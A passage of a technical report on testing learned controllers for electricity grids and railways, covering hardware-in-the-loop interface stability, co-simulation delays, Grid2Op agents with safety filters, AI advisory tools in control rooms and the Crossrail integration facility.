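Each pass reverses the error and multiplies its size by R_sim/R_hw. The error dies out only if the simulated resistance is smaller than the real one. Here are both cases with a 30 V source and an initial error of 1 V:

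| Pass | 1 Ω simulated, 2 Ω real (correct voltage 20 V) | 2 Ω simulated, 1 Ω real (correct voltage 10 V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 V | 11 V |
| 1 | 19.5 V | 8 V |
| 2 | 20.25 V | 14 V |
| 3 | 19.875 V | 2 V |
| 4 | 20.06 V | 26 V |

Both circuits would be stable if the same resistors were wired directly together, because the voltage and current would settle together. The instability exists only because the rig calculates one from an old value of the other. A faster rig is still unstable, and its error grows faster because it doubles on every pass and the passes come sooner. Ten doublings, which increase the error about a thousandfold, take 5.9 ms with the switching amplifier's delay and 1.25 ms with the linear amplifier's.

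Resch and colleagues tested this limit with a 28.6 Ω load, gradually raising the simulated resistance. With the switching amplifier, the waveforms became distorted at about 47 to 50 Ω, rather than at the 28.6 Ω predicted by the simple theory. The loop was more stable than predicted because the amplifier responded too slowly to pass on the fastest errors. With the linear amplifier, noise in the measured current set off oscillations, and the team could not get a stable test until they added a filter.

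Ordinary household tests are well within the limit. In the same team's example, the street supply has a resistance of 0.1 Ω and the household load has 28.6 Ω. Testing a powerful device on a weak line is harder. A 100 kVA inverter on a 400 V supply has a rated impedance (the alternating-current counterpart of resistance) of 1.6 Ω, so the simple interface nears its limit as the simulated line's impedance approaches 1.6 Ω. Voltage control is also hardest on weak lines, so the interface is most likely to fail in the most important tests.

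Resistive circuits are also easier to analyse than real lines, which have inductance. Inductance opposes rapid changes in current and dominates at high frequencies. If the simulated inductance exceeds the real device's, the plain interface is unstable whatever the resistances are. An inverter also adjusts its current in response to the voltage, so a calculation that treats it as a fixed resistor can overestimate the rig's stability. The inverter's effective impedance can change during a test, and a learned controller may change it in ways nobody predicted. *Assessment and Development of Stability Enhancing Methods* (Guillo-Sansano, Syed and colleagues, 2019) addresses such changes with an interface that adapts during the test.

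### How delay creates false reactive power

Even on a stable rig, the measured current reaches the model late. A delay of T seconds shifts the phase of a signal of frequency f by 360° × f × T, so a 100 µs delay shifts a 50 Hz current by 1.8° and a 1 kHz component by 36°. The switching amplifier's 590 µs delay shifts them by 10.6° and 212°. The 1 kHz component therefore arrives more than half a cycle late, which makes a rig with this amplifier a poor guide to how inverters interact at that frequency.

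The smaller shift at 50 Hz also matters to a voltage controller, because a load whose current lags its voltage absorbs reactive power. A real 10 kW heater absorbs almost none, but in the model it would appear to absorb about 0.3 kvar with a 100 µs delay and about 1.8 kvar with a 590 µs delay. This false load would change the simulated feeder voltage, and the controller would try to correct the change.

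Engineers often stabilise the loop with a low-pass filter, which weakens rapid variations in the measured current before they reach the model. *Operational Range of Several Interface Algorithms for Different Power Hardware-In-The-Loop Setups* (Brandl, 2017) reports calculations in which a 1 kHz filter raised the highest stable impedance ratio from 1 to 3.13. But the filter also adds to the delay in the current signal.

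In a test by Resch and colleagues with a household load and a real solar inverter, the current began to oscillate when the inverter synchronised with the simulated grid. A filter stopped the oscillation, but the total time shift grew to 1.56 ms, or 28° at 50 Hz, and the power factor of a purely resistive load fell from 1 to 0.88. At that shift, a 10 kW heater would appear to absorb about 4.7 kvar of reactive power.

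The paper gives the filter's cut-off frequency as 1 kHz, but a simple 1 kHz filter would delay a 50 Hz current by about 0.16 ms, not the reported 0.97 ms. The reported delay and the paper's calculated stability limits both fit a cut-off of 1,000 radians per second, or 159 Hz. A 1 kHz filter would have left the power factor at about 0.97, but it would have stabilised the loop much less.

The team corrected this by delaying the current a further 18.44 ms, making the total delay exactly one 50 Hz cycle. In steady conditions, the waveforms line up again and the false reactive power disappears. But after a sudden change, the model receives the inverter's response a full cycle late, so the correction is unsuitable for testing fast reactions.

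### Better interfaces and their price

The damping impedance method tackles the instability more directly. Engineers put a linking resistor R_link on both sides of the interface, one real and one simulated, and add a simulated resistor R* that imitates the device. For resistances, each pass now multiplies the size of an error by

R_sim × |R_hw − R*| / [(R_hw + R_link)(R_sim + R_link + R*)]

If the imitation is exact, the numerator is zero and the error disappears after one pass. A rough guess is often enough. In the unstable case above, with 2 Ω simulated and 1 Ω real, adding a 1 Ω linking resistor and an imitation that is 50% too high, at 1.5 Ω, gives a factor of 2 × 0.5/(2 × 4.5), or one-ninth. The error then shrinks to a ninth of its size on each pass instead of doubling.

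Brandl compared the methods in a laboratory with a real load of 53 Ω. The ideal transformer method, even with a filter, was stable only up to a ratio of about 1.5, but the damping impedance method stayed stable throughout the experiment. However, its real linking resistor was 104.9 Ω, about twice the load, so it would consume about twice as much power as the device under test. The method also needs a reasonable model of the device, and Resch and colleagues point out that a perfect model would make the test unnecessary.

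*Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching* (Eid, Meagher and colleagues, 2025) treats the interface as a control problem and uses optimisation to make the voltages and currents match those of a directly connected circuit. The paper compares this interface with the ideal transformer method at different short-circuit ratios, which measure the grid's strength relative to the device. The ideal transformer method worked well at ratios of 5 and above, became much less accurate at 2 and was unstable at 1. The new interface remained stable and acceptably accurate from 200 down to 0.1.

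That range would cover very weak rural lines, but the device tested was a set of electric heaters, which behave almost like ideal resistors. The design needs models of the grid, the amplifier and the device, and the method has no formal protection against errors in those models. An inverter run by a neural network would be a much harder test.

### Several simulators at once

A co-simulation may run the feeder and the voltage controller in separate simulators. Between data exchanges, each simulator uses old or estimated values from the other, so the way they exchange data can change the result.

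Suppose that the feeder voltage is 2% too high. Every half-second, the controller adjusts its reactive power to cancel the whole deviation that it measures, and the simulators exchange values at the same interval. If they run one after another, the controller gets the newest voltage each time, and the deviation goes from 2% to 0 and stays there. If they run in parallel, each uses the other's value from the previous exchange. The controller then keeps correcting a deviation that it has already removed:

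2%, 2%, 0, −2%, −2%, 0, 2%, 2%, …

Both runs use the same feeder and controller and differ only in the coordinating program's settings. Let xₙ be the deviation at exchange n, and g the fraction of the measured deviation that the controller corrects. The sequential scheme gives xₙ₊₁ = (1 − g)xₙ, so the deviation settles for any g between 0 and 2. The parallel scheme gives xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − g xₙ₋₁, so the deviation settles only if g is between 0 and 1.

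The sequential result can be wrong. If the real meter delivers its readings half a second late, the oscillation is real and the sequential scheme hides it. Testers have to find out which delays exist in the plant, model those explicitly and make the artificial ones much shorter. In this example, exchanging data every 10 ms would make the artificial delay almost harmless but would require 50 times as many exchanges.

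Long intervals between exchanges can also hide fast oscillations. If two inverters oscillate against each other five times a second and the simulators exchange values once a second, every exchange happens at the same point in the cycle, so the receiving simulator gets a constant voltage.

Some co-simulations repeat each interval until the exchanged values agree, which removes much of the error. This isn't possible across the boundary with hardware, because a real device can't repeat the last 10 ms. *Using Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop Experiments together with Co-simulation* (2017) lists alternatives for the power interface, including filtering the signal and extrapolating it to compensate for the delay. Extrapolation works for smooth changes but will be wrong at the moment of an unexpected fault.

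The best solution is often to divide the model where the plant already has a suitable delay. Electrical waves take about 50 µs to travel along 15 km of overhead line. Faruque and colleagues describe how simulators use this delay. If the wave takes longer than one time step to cross a line, the simulators at either end can exchange values without adding any artificial delay.

Another good place to divide the plant is at a part that changes slowly. ABB had to simulate a converter between the 50 Hz national grid and a 16.7 Hz railway supply, but the converter was too big for one simulator. Ionutiu and colleagues divided it at the direct-current link between its two halves, where the voltage is fairly steady. They warn that a badly chosen division can give wrong results or make the simulation unstable.

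Three widely used tools handle different parts of this work:

- HELICS, which several US national laboratories developed, coordinates large groups of simulators. Each one asks to advance to a certain time, and HELICS grants the request once no other simulator can still send it data for an earlier time.
- mosaik, from the German research institute OFFIS, lets a tester write a short Python program that lists the simulators and connects their outputs and inputs. It then works out the order in which they run. If two simulators depend on each other, the tester has to state how to break the loop, typically by delaying one of the connections by a step.
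- The Functional Mock-up Interface is a standard format for packaging a model, so that an inverter manufacturer can give a grid operator a working model without revealing its design. In the co-simulation version, the package usually contains its own equation solver. A separate program still has to coordinate the packages.

None of these tools can determine whether a delay belongs to the plant, but mosaik's delayed connections are explicit, so a reviewer can at least see where the tester chose to add a delay.

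### The timing of a learned controller

During training, a simulator normally pauses while the neural network calculates its next action. On a rig, the plant keeps running, so the network's inference time (the time it takes to produce an output) adds another delay to the control loop.

A small network with 10 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output needs 4,800 multiplications per decision (10 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64). A 100 MHz microcontroller that does one multiplication and its accompanying addition per clock cycle would take 48 µs. With 256 units in each layer, the network would need 68,352 multiplications and take 684 µs. Actual times would be longer because the processor must also fetch the weights from memory. Either network would be fast enough for a voltage controller that acts every half-second, but the larger one would be too slow for a train converter's 100–300 µs control cycle.

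If the calculation misses its deadline, the device typically keeps the previous command, which adds a full control cycle of delay. The longest inference time therefore matters more than the average. A fixed network on a simple microcontroller takes nearly the same time for every decision. On an ordinary computer or a shared graphics processor, other tasks can interrupt the network and cause large variations in timing, known as jitter. For a controller that acts every 200 µs, a delay that affects one decision in a million occurs about once every 200 seconds.

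Jitter can also distort the controller's inputs. The DLR team's voltage controller used the voltage's rate of change, which software usually calculates by dividing the change between two readings by the time between them. If the program divides by 0.5 seconds but the readings are 0.6 seconds apart, the calculated rate is 20% too high. This error doesn't appear in a simulator with regular time steps.

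Developers often reduce a neural network's numerical precision so that it fits on a small chip, for example by replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, which can take only 256 values. If those values cover voltages from 0 to 120% of nominal, neighbouring values are 0.47% apart. The DLR reward favoured voltages within 0.5% of nominal, a band that would contain only two or three of these values. Rescaling the input to cover 90% to 110% would reduce the spacing to 0.08%.

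The controller's output is also limited to 256 values, which are about 0.47 kvar apart over the range from −60 to +60 kvar. If the feeder needs an amount between two of these values, the controller may switch back and forth between them indefinitely. Comparing the original and reduced networks on recorded data would show only a small difference, because recorded voltages don't respond to the switching. The rig therefore needs to run the reduced network on the chip that will go into service.

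Sensor delays can be more damaging because training without them may favor a controller that performs badly when they are present. In a simulator with instant measurements, the controller that cancels the whole voltage deviation in one step (g = 1 in the co-simulation example) gets the best score, but a measurement delay of one control step makes it oscillate indefinitely. If training includes that delay, the controller that settles fastest corrects only a quarter of the measured deviation at each step. Developers can add realistic delays to the training simulator and give the network its own recent commands as inputs, so that it can account for corrections that the measurements don't yet show.

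An experiment with a conventional controller gives a rough idea of how large these effects are in a slow application. In *Experimental Multi-site Testbed for Advanced Control and Optimization of Hybrid Energy Systems*, Omidi, Mishra and Almassalkhi (2025) used batteries to smooth the output of a solar plant, controlling them with a 30-minute moving average. The root-mean-square difference between the smoothed power on the rig and in the simulation was 2.4% of maximum power. They attributed this to communication delay, rounding of the analogue signals, sensor noise and sampling. A 30-minute average is very insensitive to such errors, so a neural network that reacts strongly to each new reading could do considerably worse on the same rig.

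## How grid operators test learned controllers

Transmission operators run the high-voltage network between power stations and the local lines that supply homes. Much of their work is preventing overloads. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and if it disconnects, its power moves to neighbouring lines and may overload those too. Researchers have trained reinforcement learning agents to help, often on a simulator called Grid2Op. Few of these agents have gone beyond simulation, and the AI tools now reaching control rooms mostly advise operators.

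### What an agent sees and does in Grid2Op

RTE, the French transmission operator, developed the Grid2Op simulator and used it for a series of contests called "Learning to Run a Power Network". *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz, turned Grid2Op into a standard set of tasks. In each task, the agent has to keep a network running for a simulated month, or about 8,000 five-minute steps.

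At every step, the agent receives the output of each generator, the demand at each load and the share of each line's capacity in use. It also receives the planned maintenance schedule and the time each disconnected line must stay out of service. It can then change how the network is connected, which costs almost nothing, or change the output of power stations, whose owners need compensation.

The second option takes place inside substations, where lines, generators and loads connect to heavy conductors called busbars. When they all share one busbar, power can pass from any line to any other. Splitting them between two busbars forces some of the power to take a different route, which can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere.

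A small substation with four lines, two generators and a load, each connected to either of two busbars, has 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements, or 64 if mirror images count as one. Excluding unsuitable arrangements, such as those that would cut a generator or load off from every line, leaves 55. A single substation in the larger networks can have more than 65,000.

After each action, Grid2Op calculates the new power flows and moves on to the next five minutes of demand and weather. It disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps. In the harder tasks, a simulated opponent also disconnects lines without warning. The run ends early if demand goes unmet or part of the network becomes isolated. The agent's reward at each step is

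R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost,

where the three terms reward staying in operation, penalise overloads and penalise expense. The designers choose the weights α, β and η, and in doing so decide how much overloading is worth a given saving.

Marchesini and colleagues used three standard reinforcement learning algorithms to train agents to change the network's connections. They also tried adding two simple rules based on operators' practice. One rule has the agent do nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity, and the other uses those periods to restore the original connections. The table shows the share of the month that the best agent survived when it could choose from 50 actions.

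| Substations | Lines | Disturbances | Best agent alone | Best agent with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | Maintenance | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 36 | 59 | Maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 | 186 | Maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 | 186 | Maintenance and opponent | 0.07 | 0.28 |

On the largest network with an opponent, the best result corresponds to about eight days. Training with explicit safety constraints worsened the results. Even on the smallest network, the constrained agent failed to control the grid and overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents.

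A specialised agent can do better than these figures, because each training run was limited to 48 hours and the algorithms were mostly standard. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a much stronger agent, adapted from the winner of a 2023 contest, for comparison on a 118-bus network. That agent combines earlier approaches with hand-written safety rules, but it is closely fitted to one network and its list of possible actions.

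Marchesini and colleagues chose the 50 actions by running possible actions in the Grid2Op simulator for 72 hours and keeping those that let the network survive longest. An action that works only because of a modelling error could therefore get onto the list before training begins.

### What Grid2Op leaves out

Working with operators gave Marchesini and colleagues a fairly specific list of what a realistic version would need. Real transmission networks have hundreds to thousands of buses (connection points in the network model), and Grid2Op's demand and generation data are synthetic. Other omissions affect what an agent learns to do:

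- **Loss of any one component.** Operators have to keep the network in a state where it would survive the failure of any single line or generator, a requirement known as N-1 security. Grid2Op's opponent disconnects lines at random, so an agent can finish the month with a good score because the one dangerous line happened not to fail. Checking all 186 lines of the largest network at every step would take about 1.5 million extra power-flow calculations per simulated month.
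- **Overloads.** Real operators try to prevent overheating at all costs. In Grid2Op, a line can be overloaded for two steps, or ten minutes, without disconnecting. The agent loses some reward but may learn that brief overloads are acceptable.
- **Switching limits.** In a real substation, equipment often can't connect to every busbar, and there are limits on how much can connect to each. Some of the agent's preferred actions may be physically impossible. Engineers also disagree about how often they can operate a switch without wearing it out.
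- **Maintenance.** Some work requires people on site and some can be done remotely, but the simulator treats both alike.

Grid2Op calculates only the steady-state power flows for each five-minute step, so it cannot show whether an agent causes voltage swings that last a few seconds. Finding those swings requires a more detailed simulation or a hardware rig.

### Filtering actions before they reach the grid

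Since training can't guarantee safe behaviour, developers often put a runtime safety filter between the agent and the grid. The filter is a conventional program that predicts the result of each proposed action and blocks any that would break a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests one on Grid2Op. The agent can do nothing or disconnect a single line. The filter simulates the proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its capacity.

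In 20 runs on a 14-bus network, each with a line forced out of service, an unfiltered agent survived an average of 50 out of 200 steps. Adding the filter raised the average to 158. With the filter, a two-layer agent whose upper layer chooses general goals survived all 200 steps.

The paper calls the filter's limits hard constraints, but the filtered single-layer agent's peak line loading still averaged 114%. A filter can only choose among the available actions, and if the outage has already overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves it overloaded. Testers therefore need to check that the fallback action is safe in the situations where the filter is likely to use it.

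The large-network results show little benefit from filtering. Every version survived all 200 steps (less than 17 simulated hours), and average peak loading was 88% for the plain unfiltered agent and 87% for the complete system. The paper seems to be an unfinished draft, since it still contains a note to replace the figures, so its numbers need confirmation.

A more general problem is that Malik's filter makes its predictions with the same simulator that stands in for the real grid. On a live network, the model would be somewhat wrong. If the true loading of a line is (1 + ε) times the predicted loading, the filter's threshold must be no higher than 1/(1 + ε) to keep the true loading below 100%. A 98% threshold therefore allows for an underestimate of only about 2%. Allowing for a 5% error would require a threshold of 95.2%, and the filter would block more of the useful actions.

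*Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives many reasons why operators' models can differ from the real grid, including changes in equipment and manufacturers' secret control software. A fair test of a filter would give it a deliberately inaccurate model. It would also run long enough to reveal delayed overloads, such as those caused by a switching action that is harmless at 3 pm but leaves too few lines for the evening peak. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead may miss these overloads.

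### Training on a wrong model and testing on a right one

In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced such errors into training. Several of the researchers work at ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states. The agents choose voltage settings for generators or other equipment to bring every voltage to between 95% and 105% of nominal.

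The team trained agents on four versions of a network: an exact model, one with an 8% error in a single line's impedance, one with a 20% error in a single line's impedance, and one with random errors of up to 20% in every line's impedance. It then tested all the agents on the exact model, which represented the real grid. Each round had 10,000 training episodes and 5,000 test episodes, and the team repeated the rounds with different random seeds.

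On a synthetic 200-bus network, the agents trained on wrong models did nearly as well as the others and usually corrected the voltages with one set of commands. When the team also rewarded them for reducing energy losses, the modelling errors raised losses somewhat. The errors probably mattered less for voltage because the target is a band 10 percentage points wide. A setting that is slightly off still falls within the band, whereas any deviation from the best setting adds to the losses.

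The researchers then trained an agent on ISO New England's network model, simplified to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches, with 20 selected outages of one or two components. In 5,000 further tests with ten outages new to the agent, it corrected every voltage violation in one action.

This is encouraging evidence that the agent can handle changes to the network, which caused problems for the simple learned curves described earlier. But 3,400 branches give almost 5.8 million possible pairs, and the 5,000 tests covered only ten outages, so they give much less evidence about the rest. In the tests with the original 20 outages, the agent also received the maximum score when losing a line happened to fix the voltages before the agent had acted.

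Shi and colleagues also found that an agent may adjust equipment far more than necessary. On the 200-bus network, one agent controlled 17 transformers with adjustable voltage ratios. Each adjustment wears the transformer's moving parts. With no reward for leaving equipment alone, the agent adjusted all 17 in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. It made fewer adjustments once the reward included a bonus for each transformer it left unchanged.

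Despite the paper's title, all of this took place in simulation. The inaccurate models used the right equations with wrong parameter values, so the results don't show how the agents would handle equipment that the model omits or represents with the wrong equations.

### Two laboratory experiments

Hardware tests can reveal some of the differences between a simulated grid and a real one. The DLR experiment in *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* used a simulated low-voltage network with ten connection points, one of which was real power equipment. During training, the power fed in at that point changed to a random value between 0 and 8 kW every 50 seconds, and the agent chose a new reactive power setting every second. The final test lasted 4,000 half-second steps, or about 33 minutes.

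The voltage responded to a change in power about a second later on the hardware than in the software model, so the agent had to make one extra decision before the effect appeared. The response was also larger. With 3 kW of real power and no reactive power, the voltage rose by about 0.4% in software and more than 0.6% on the hardware. The target band was 0.5%, so only the hardware voltage needed correcting.

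The test couldn't show how the agent would handle an emergency. The simulated network was so stable that no load change within the rig's limits would have pushed the voltage past the 10% limit that applies on real networks. The team used the much narrower 0.5% band partly so that the agent would need to act.

Control-room software also needs to know the condition of the whole network, including places without reliable measurements. A state estimator works this out from the available data. *SafePowerGraph-HIL* (Ma, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned estimator. The estimator sends no commands to the grid, so this was not a closed-loop test of a controller, but its accuracy matters because a controller that relies on a bad estimate will make bad decisions.

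Researchers trained a neural network on data from an ordinary power-flow program for a nine-bus grid. They then tested it on data that came from a real-time simulator of the same grid and passed through industrial monitoring software and a cloud database. The error in the estimated voltages and phase angles rose from 0.0006 to 2.06, a factor of more than 3,000. Further training on 500 sets of real-time data reduced it only to 1.79. The error in the power at the grid's balancing point rose from 0.0003 to 0.043 and fell to 0.011 after the extra training.

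Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difference between synthetic and realistic data, but the first increase is suspiciously large. The rig contained no physical grid equipment, and two simulators of the same nine-bus network should nearly agree once conditions have settled. Mismatched conventions, such as measuring phase angles from different reference points, could produce an error this large, and Ma and colleagues don't rule this out. Such a mismatch would be worth finding before the estimator reached a control room, but it would be a data-handling mistake, not evidence that learned estimators fail on realistic grids.

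### The rigs operators already have

Operators have built much more elaborate rigs than these for conventional controls. Some of the most realistic are replicas of the control cabinets of high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) links. Such a link converts alternating current to direct current at one end and back at the other, for example to send power through an undersea cable. Its behaviour depends heavily on the manufacturer's control software, which the operator usually can't inspect.

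To run a hardware-in-the-loop test of the product in service, the operator buys a second set of control cabinets, with the same processors and software as the ones on site, and connects them to a real-time simulator of the converters, cables and grid.

RTE keeps replicas for links including the one between France and Spain, and the National HVDC Centre near Glasgow has them for links in Scotland. Engineers use replicas to test software updates before installing them, reproduce disturbances recorded on the real link, and check whether converters from different manufacturers interfere with one another.

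Several operators and research institutes also run general real-time simulation centres. Hydro-Québec's research institute originally developed Hypersim, the simulator that Ma and colleagues used. The National Laboratory of the Rockies has a test bed for distribution management systems, the software with which utilities monitor and control local, lower-voltage networks. The utility's software runs against a simulated network, and researchers can connect real devices through amplifiers. One early study, with the utility Xcel Energy, examined how errors in Xcel's network model affect conventional voltage optimisation.

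Published work from all these rigs deals almost entirely with conventional software. The rigs could also test learned controllers, but one complication is keeping the replica identical to the original. Retraining a neural network changes its behaviour without changing its code, so engineers would have to track its weights as carefully as they track software versions. A controller that kept learning on site would soon differ from its replica.

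Time also limits what operators can test on a real-time rig. A month-long Grid2Op episode would take a month to run, so they could test only selected hours, probably chosen from the worst simulated ones. For an agent that acts every five minutes, the rig would mainly help operators check its connection to the real control-room software, including how it handles missing measurements and delayed messages. For a fast voltage controller inside an inverter, they could also see whether the controller disturbs the rest of the grid, provided the interface between the hardware and the simulated grid is stable.

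### Learned tools in control rooms

The Chinese utility State Grid probably has the best-documented case of a reinforcement learning agent reaching a transmission control room. Its US research company developed a voltage controller called Grid Mind, which Shi and Wang presented to the US energy regulator in June 2019 (*Grid Mind*, 2019). The agent measures voltages across the network and chooses settings for the generators.

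*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) describes an early test on a small simulated network with five generators. With one line out of service in each episode, the agent brought all voltages within limits in 83.8% of test episodes. A failure rate of about one in six would be far too high for a controller acting alone, but the agent could still be useful as an adviser if operators can recognise its bad suggestions.

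In a 2020 paper, Grid Mind's developers described a later prototype in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. It exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and proposed actions in less than a second. The team tested it on snapshots of the actual grid, which supplied real starting conditions, but a model calculated the effects of the agent's actions. The reported improvements in voltage and losses were therefore predicted rather than measured.

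The published accounts don't make clear whether Grid Mind has ever acted without an operator's approval. Duan, one of the developers, calls the system autonomous on the project page *Grid Mind* but also describes its output as support for operators, which suggests an advisory role. The accounts also don't mention hardware-in-the-loop tests before the installation.

State Grid's Zhejiang company has taken part in similar research on overloaded lines. In *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Shang, Yang and colleagues trained one agent to adjust generators over a wide area and another to move demand between local substations if lines were still overloaded. They tested both agents on planning cases that the company uses to run its grid. These cases are more realistic than a synthetic network, but the tests did not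 affect the live grid.

European operators have been more cautious. RTE appears not to have given a learned agent control of its network, even though it started the contests. Its zone controllers relieve overloads automatically, but they do so by solving a conventional optimisation problem. TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, developed GridOptions, a tool that suggests how to reconnect substations to avoid the next day's expected overloads. GridOptions is closer to a search program than to a learned controller, because it finds candidates by optimisation and checks them with power-flow calculations before operators choose among them.

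The largest current effort in the United States is the Genesis Mission, a government programme to connect the national laboratories' computers, data and experimental facilities through AI. By October 2026 it had 297 projects across all fields of science, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department wants AI to speed up grid decisions by a factor of 20 to 100.

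Much of the grid work aims to speed up analysis. Medeiros Coad (2026), in *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid, Supply Chains*, describes a team that wants to predict how the grid would be affected if a storm disabled several components at once. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of simultaneous outages. A network with 186 lines has 186 possible single outages, 17,205 pairs and more than a million sets of three.

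A learned program that estimates power flows could work through grid scenarios much faster than a conventional one. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* reports that researchers validated one such program, GENCO, with a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-bus transmission network. The laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* announces a related $14.2 million project that aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours for planning new connections.

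Programs like GENCO could eventually supply the fast predictions that a runtime safety filter needs, although they don't control anything themselves. The filter would then also depend on a learned model, and testers would have to look for situations where the agent and the filter's model are both wrong at once. A year of ordinary operating data probably contains few of these.

Other Genesis tools are assistants based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind, which is unrelated to State Grid's Grid Mind, runs grid analyses on request and explains the results. Its developers emphasise that it doesn't replace operators. *Control Room of the Future*, by Choi at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, presents a tool that interprets control-room alarms and an assistant called eGridGPT, both meant to support operators.

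Most of this work was still at the testing stage in 2026. In February, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) described the programme's platform for grid operators as proposed and said operators would test it after training. In July, the laboratory announced a partnership with Amazon to try AI tools in its own grid operating centre, using scenarios such as wildfires, hurricanes and cyberattacks (PNNL, 2026). Some tools are further along. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports on a 2026 panel about field experience, with speakers from California's grid operator and elsewhere, although OATI sells such software.

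A tool that advises operators needs a different test from one that controls the grid directly, because its advice affects the grid only if an operator follows it. Checking the tool's answers against a simulator isn't enough, because the test has to show whether operators notice wrong advice, especially when they are busy and the tool has been right for weeks.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) is about AI agents that run simulation studies for transmission operators. Its requirements for operational use include that results be traceable to the underlying calculations and that a person approve critical actions. It proposes ways to measure how well such agents plan and recover from errors, but leaves the experiments for later.

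Keeping a person in charge also limits which problems the tools can solve. PNNL notes that data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, much faster than an operator can react. Advice is useful for decisions that take minutes or hours. Faster decisions require a controller that acts by itself, and tests of learned controllers provide the least evidence about this use.

### European test projects

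Two projects funded by the European Union are trying to make such tests more systematic. AI-EFFECT is linking existing laboratories and computing centres in several countries to form a shared facility for testing AI in the energy sector. A developer could then test a product against other organisations' grid models and equipment without building a rig. This would also help developers avoid training and testing on the same simulator, as long as they hadn't trained on the facility's models.

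The AI4REALNET project, which began in 2023, covers electricity, railways and air traffic control. RTE and TenneT take part. Its researchers use Grid2Op for the electricity work and study several ways of dividing work between people and AI, from an AI that only advises to one that acts under human supervision. One of the electricity use cases deals with moving an AI assistant from simulation to real operation. For the railway work, they use Flatland, a simulator in which agents direct trains through a simplified network.

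## How railways test signalling, automatic driving and dispatching

Railways already use a device called an interlocking to check every route before a train may use it. The interlocking controls the signals and the points (the movable rails at junctions) and rejects any request that could bring two trains into conflict. A learned dispatching agent can only request routes from the interlocking, so its mistakes normally cause delays rather than collisions. A learned system that detects people on the track has no such check, so it needs much stronger test evidence.

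### Why railways test off the track

Engineers can usually try new signalling on a working line only in the few hours at night between the last train and the first. Scholl Sternberg, in *Crossrail Integration Facility and Test Automation*, points out that some railways run 24 hours a day. Even with more access, deliberately putting a real railway into an awkward situation would take long negotiations and risk assessments.

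Crossrail, the project that built London's Elizabeth line, had too little track time for testing because builders were still working in the new tunnels. *Crossrail System Integration*, by McCrimmon, Afolabi and Thomas, describes safety rules that at first allowed only four test trains in the central section, and later eight. The line was meant to carry 24 trains an hour at peak times.

The equipment also came from many suppliers. Siemens provided the signalling in the tunnels, Bombardier the trains and Knorr-Bremse the platform doors. The lines at either end had older signalling, so a train crossing London has to switch between three train control systems. McCrimmon and his co-authors mention many cases in which the products on both sides of an interface met their specifications but did not work properly together.

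No laboratory can test every case. Rail Engineer, reporting a talk by Robin Lee of Park Signalling, gives the example of 30 track sections that can each be occupied or clear. Testing all 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, would take 34 years at one per second. Engineers therefore assume that each input affects only the functions related to it, and after altering an interlocking they retest only the functions related to the change. This is hard to justify for a neural network, because retraining can change its response to any input, so no part is obviously unrelated to the change.

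### Inside the Crossrail Integration Facility

Siemens built the Crossrail Integration Facility in Chippenham, Wiltshire, to find faults in the connections between systems before the systems were installed. It has 112 interfaces between real products and simulators. The real products include the control-centre software, the tunnel interlocking, the trackside and onboard train-control computers and a platform-door controller. Simulators provide the signals, points, track sensors, trains and 27 platform doors. The facility is a large hardware-in-the-loop rig for testing conventional products, not learned controllers.

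One simulated train is connected to real onboard computers. When the computers or a person at the driving desk applies power, a program calculates how the train would accelerate and generates the pulses that its wheel sensors and radar would produce. The onboard computers use these pulses to work out the train's speed and position, which the trackside equipment needs to calculate how far the train may go. The other trains are entirely simulated but communicate with the same trackside equipment.

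Scripts run most tests, day and night, without staff. For a timetable test, the software loads a standard timetable file, works out where each train should enter the simulation and starts the clock. In one stress test, engineers scheduled 30 trains an hour through the central tunnels instead of the planned 24.

The scripts operate the signaller's workstation by moving the mouse and pressing keys. Scholl Sternberg explains that a signaller sets a route by clicking the entry signal, then the exit signal, then a request button. A command sent directly to the software might set the same route but skip a check. A learned dispatcher would probably send its commands directly and could skip checks in the same way, so testers would have to connect it on the rig exactly as it would be connected in service.

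Scripts can also hide missing functions. At one stage the control-centre software could not yet request a path into the tunnels for an approaching train, so the engineers had the script make the request. This allowed other tests to go ahead, but a pass in those tests gave no evidence about the missing function.

London's transport authority, TfL, released an undated table of results from the facility. The table's file reference suggests that it dates from TfL's 2019/20 financial year, at least two years before the line opened in May 2022.

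| Test book | Passed | Partly passed | Not passed | Other | Nominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System functions | 14 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 23 |
| Regression | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Route accessibility | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Scenarios | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
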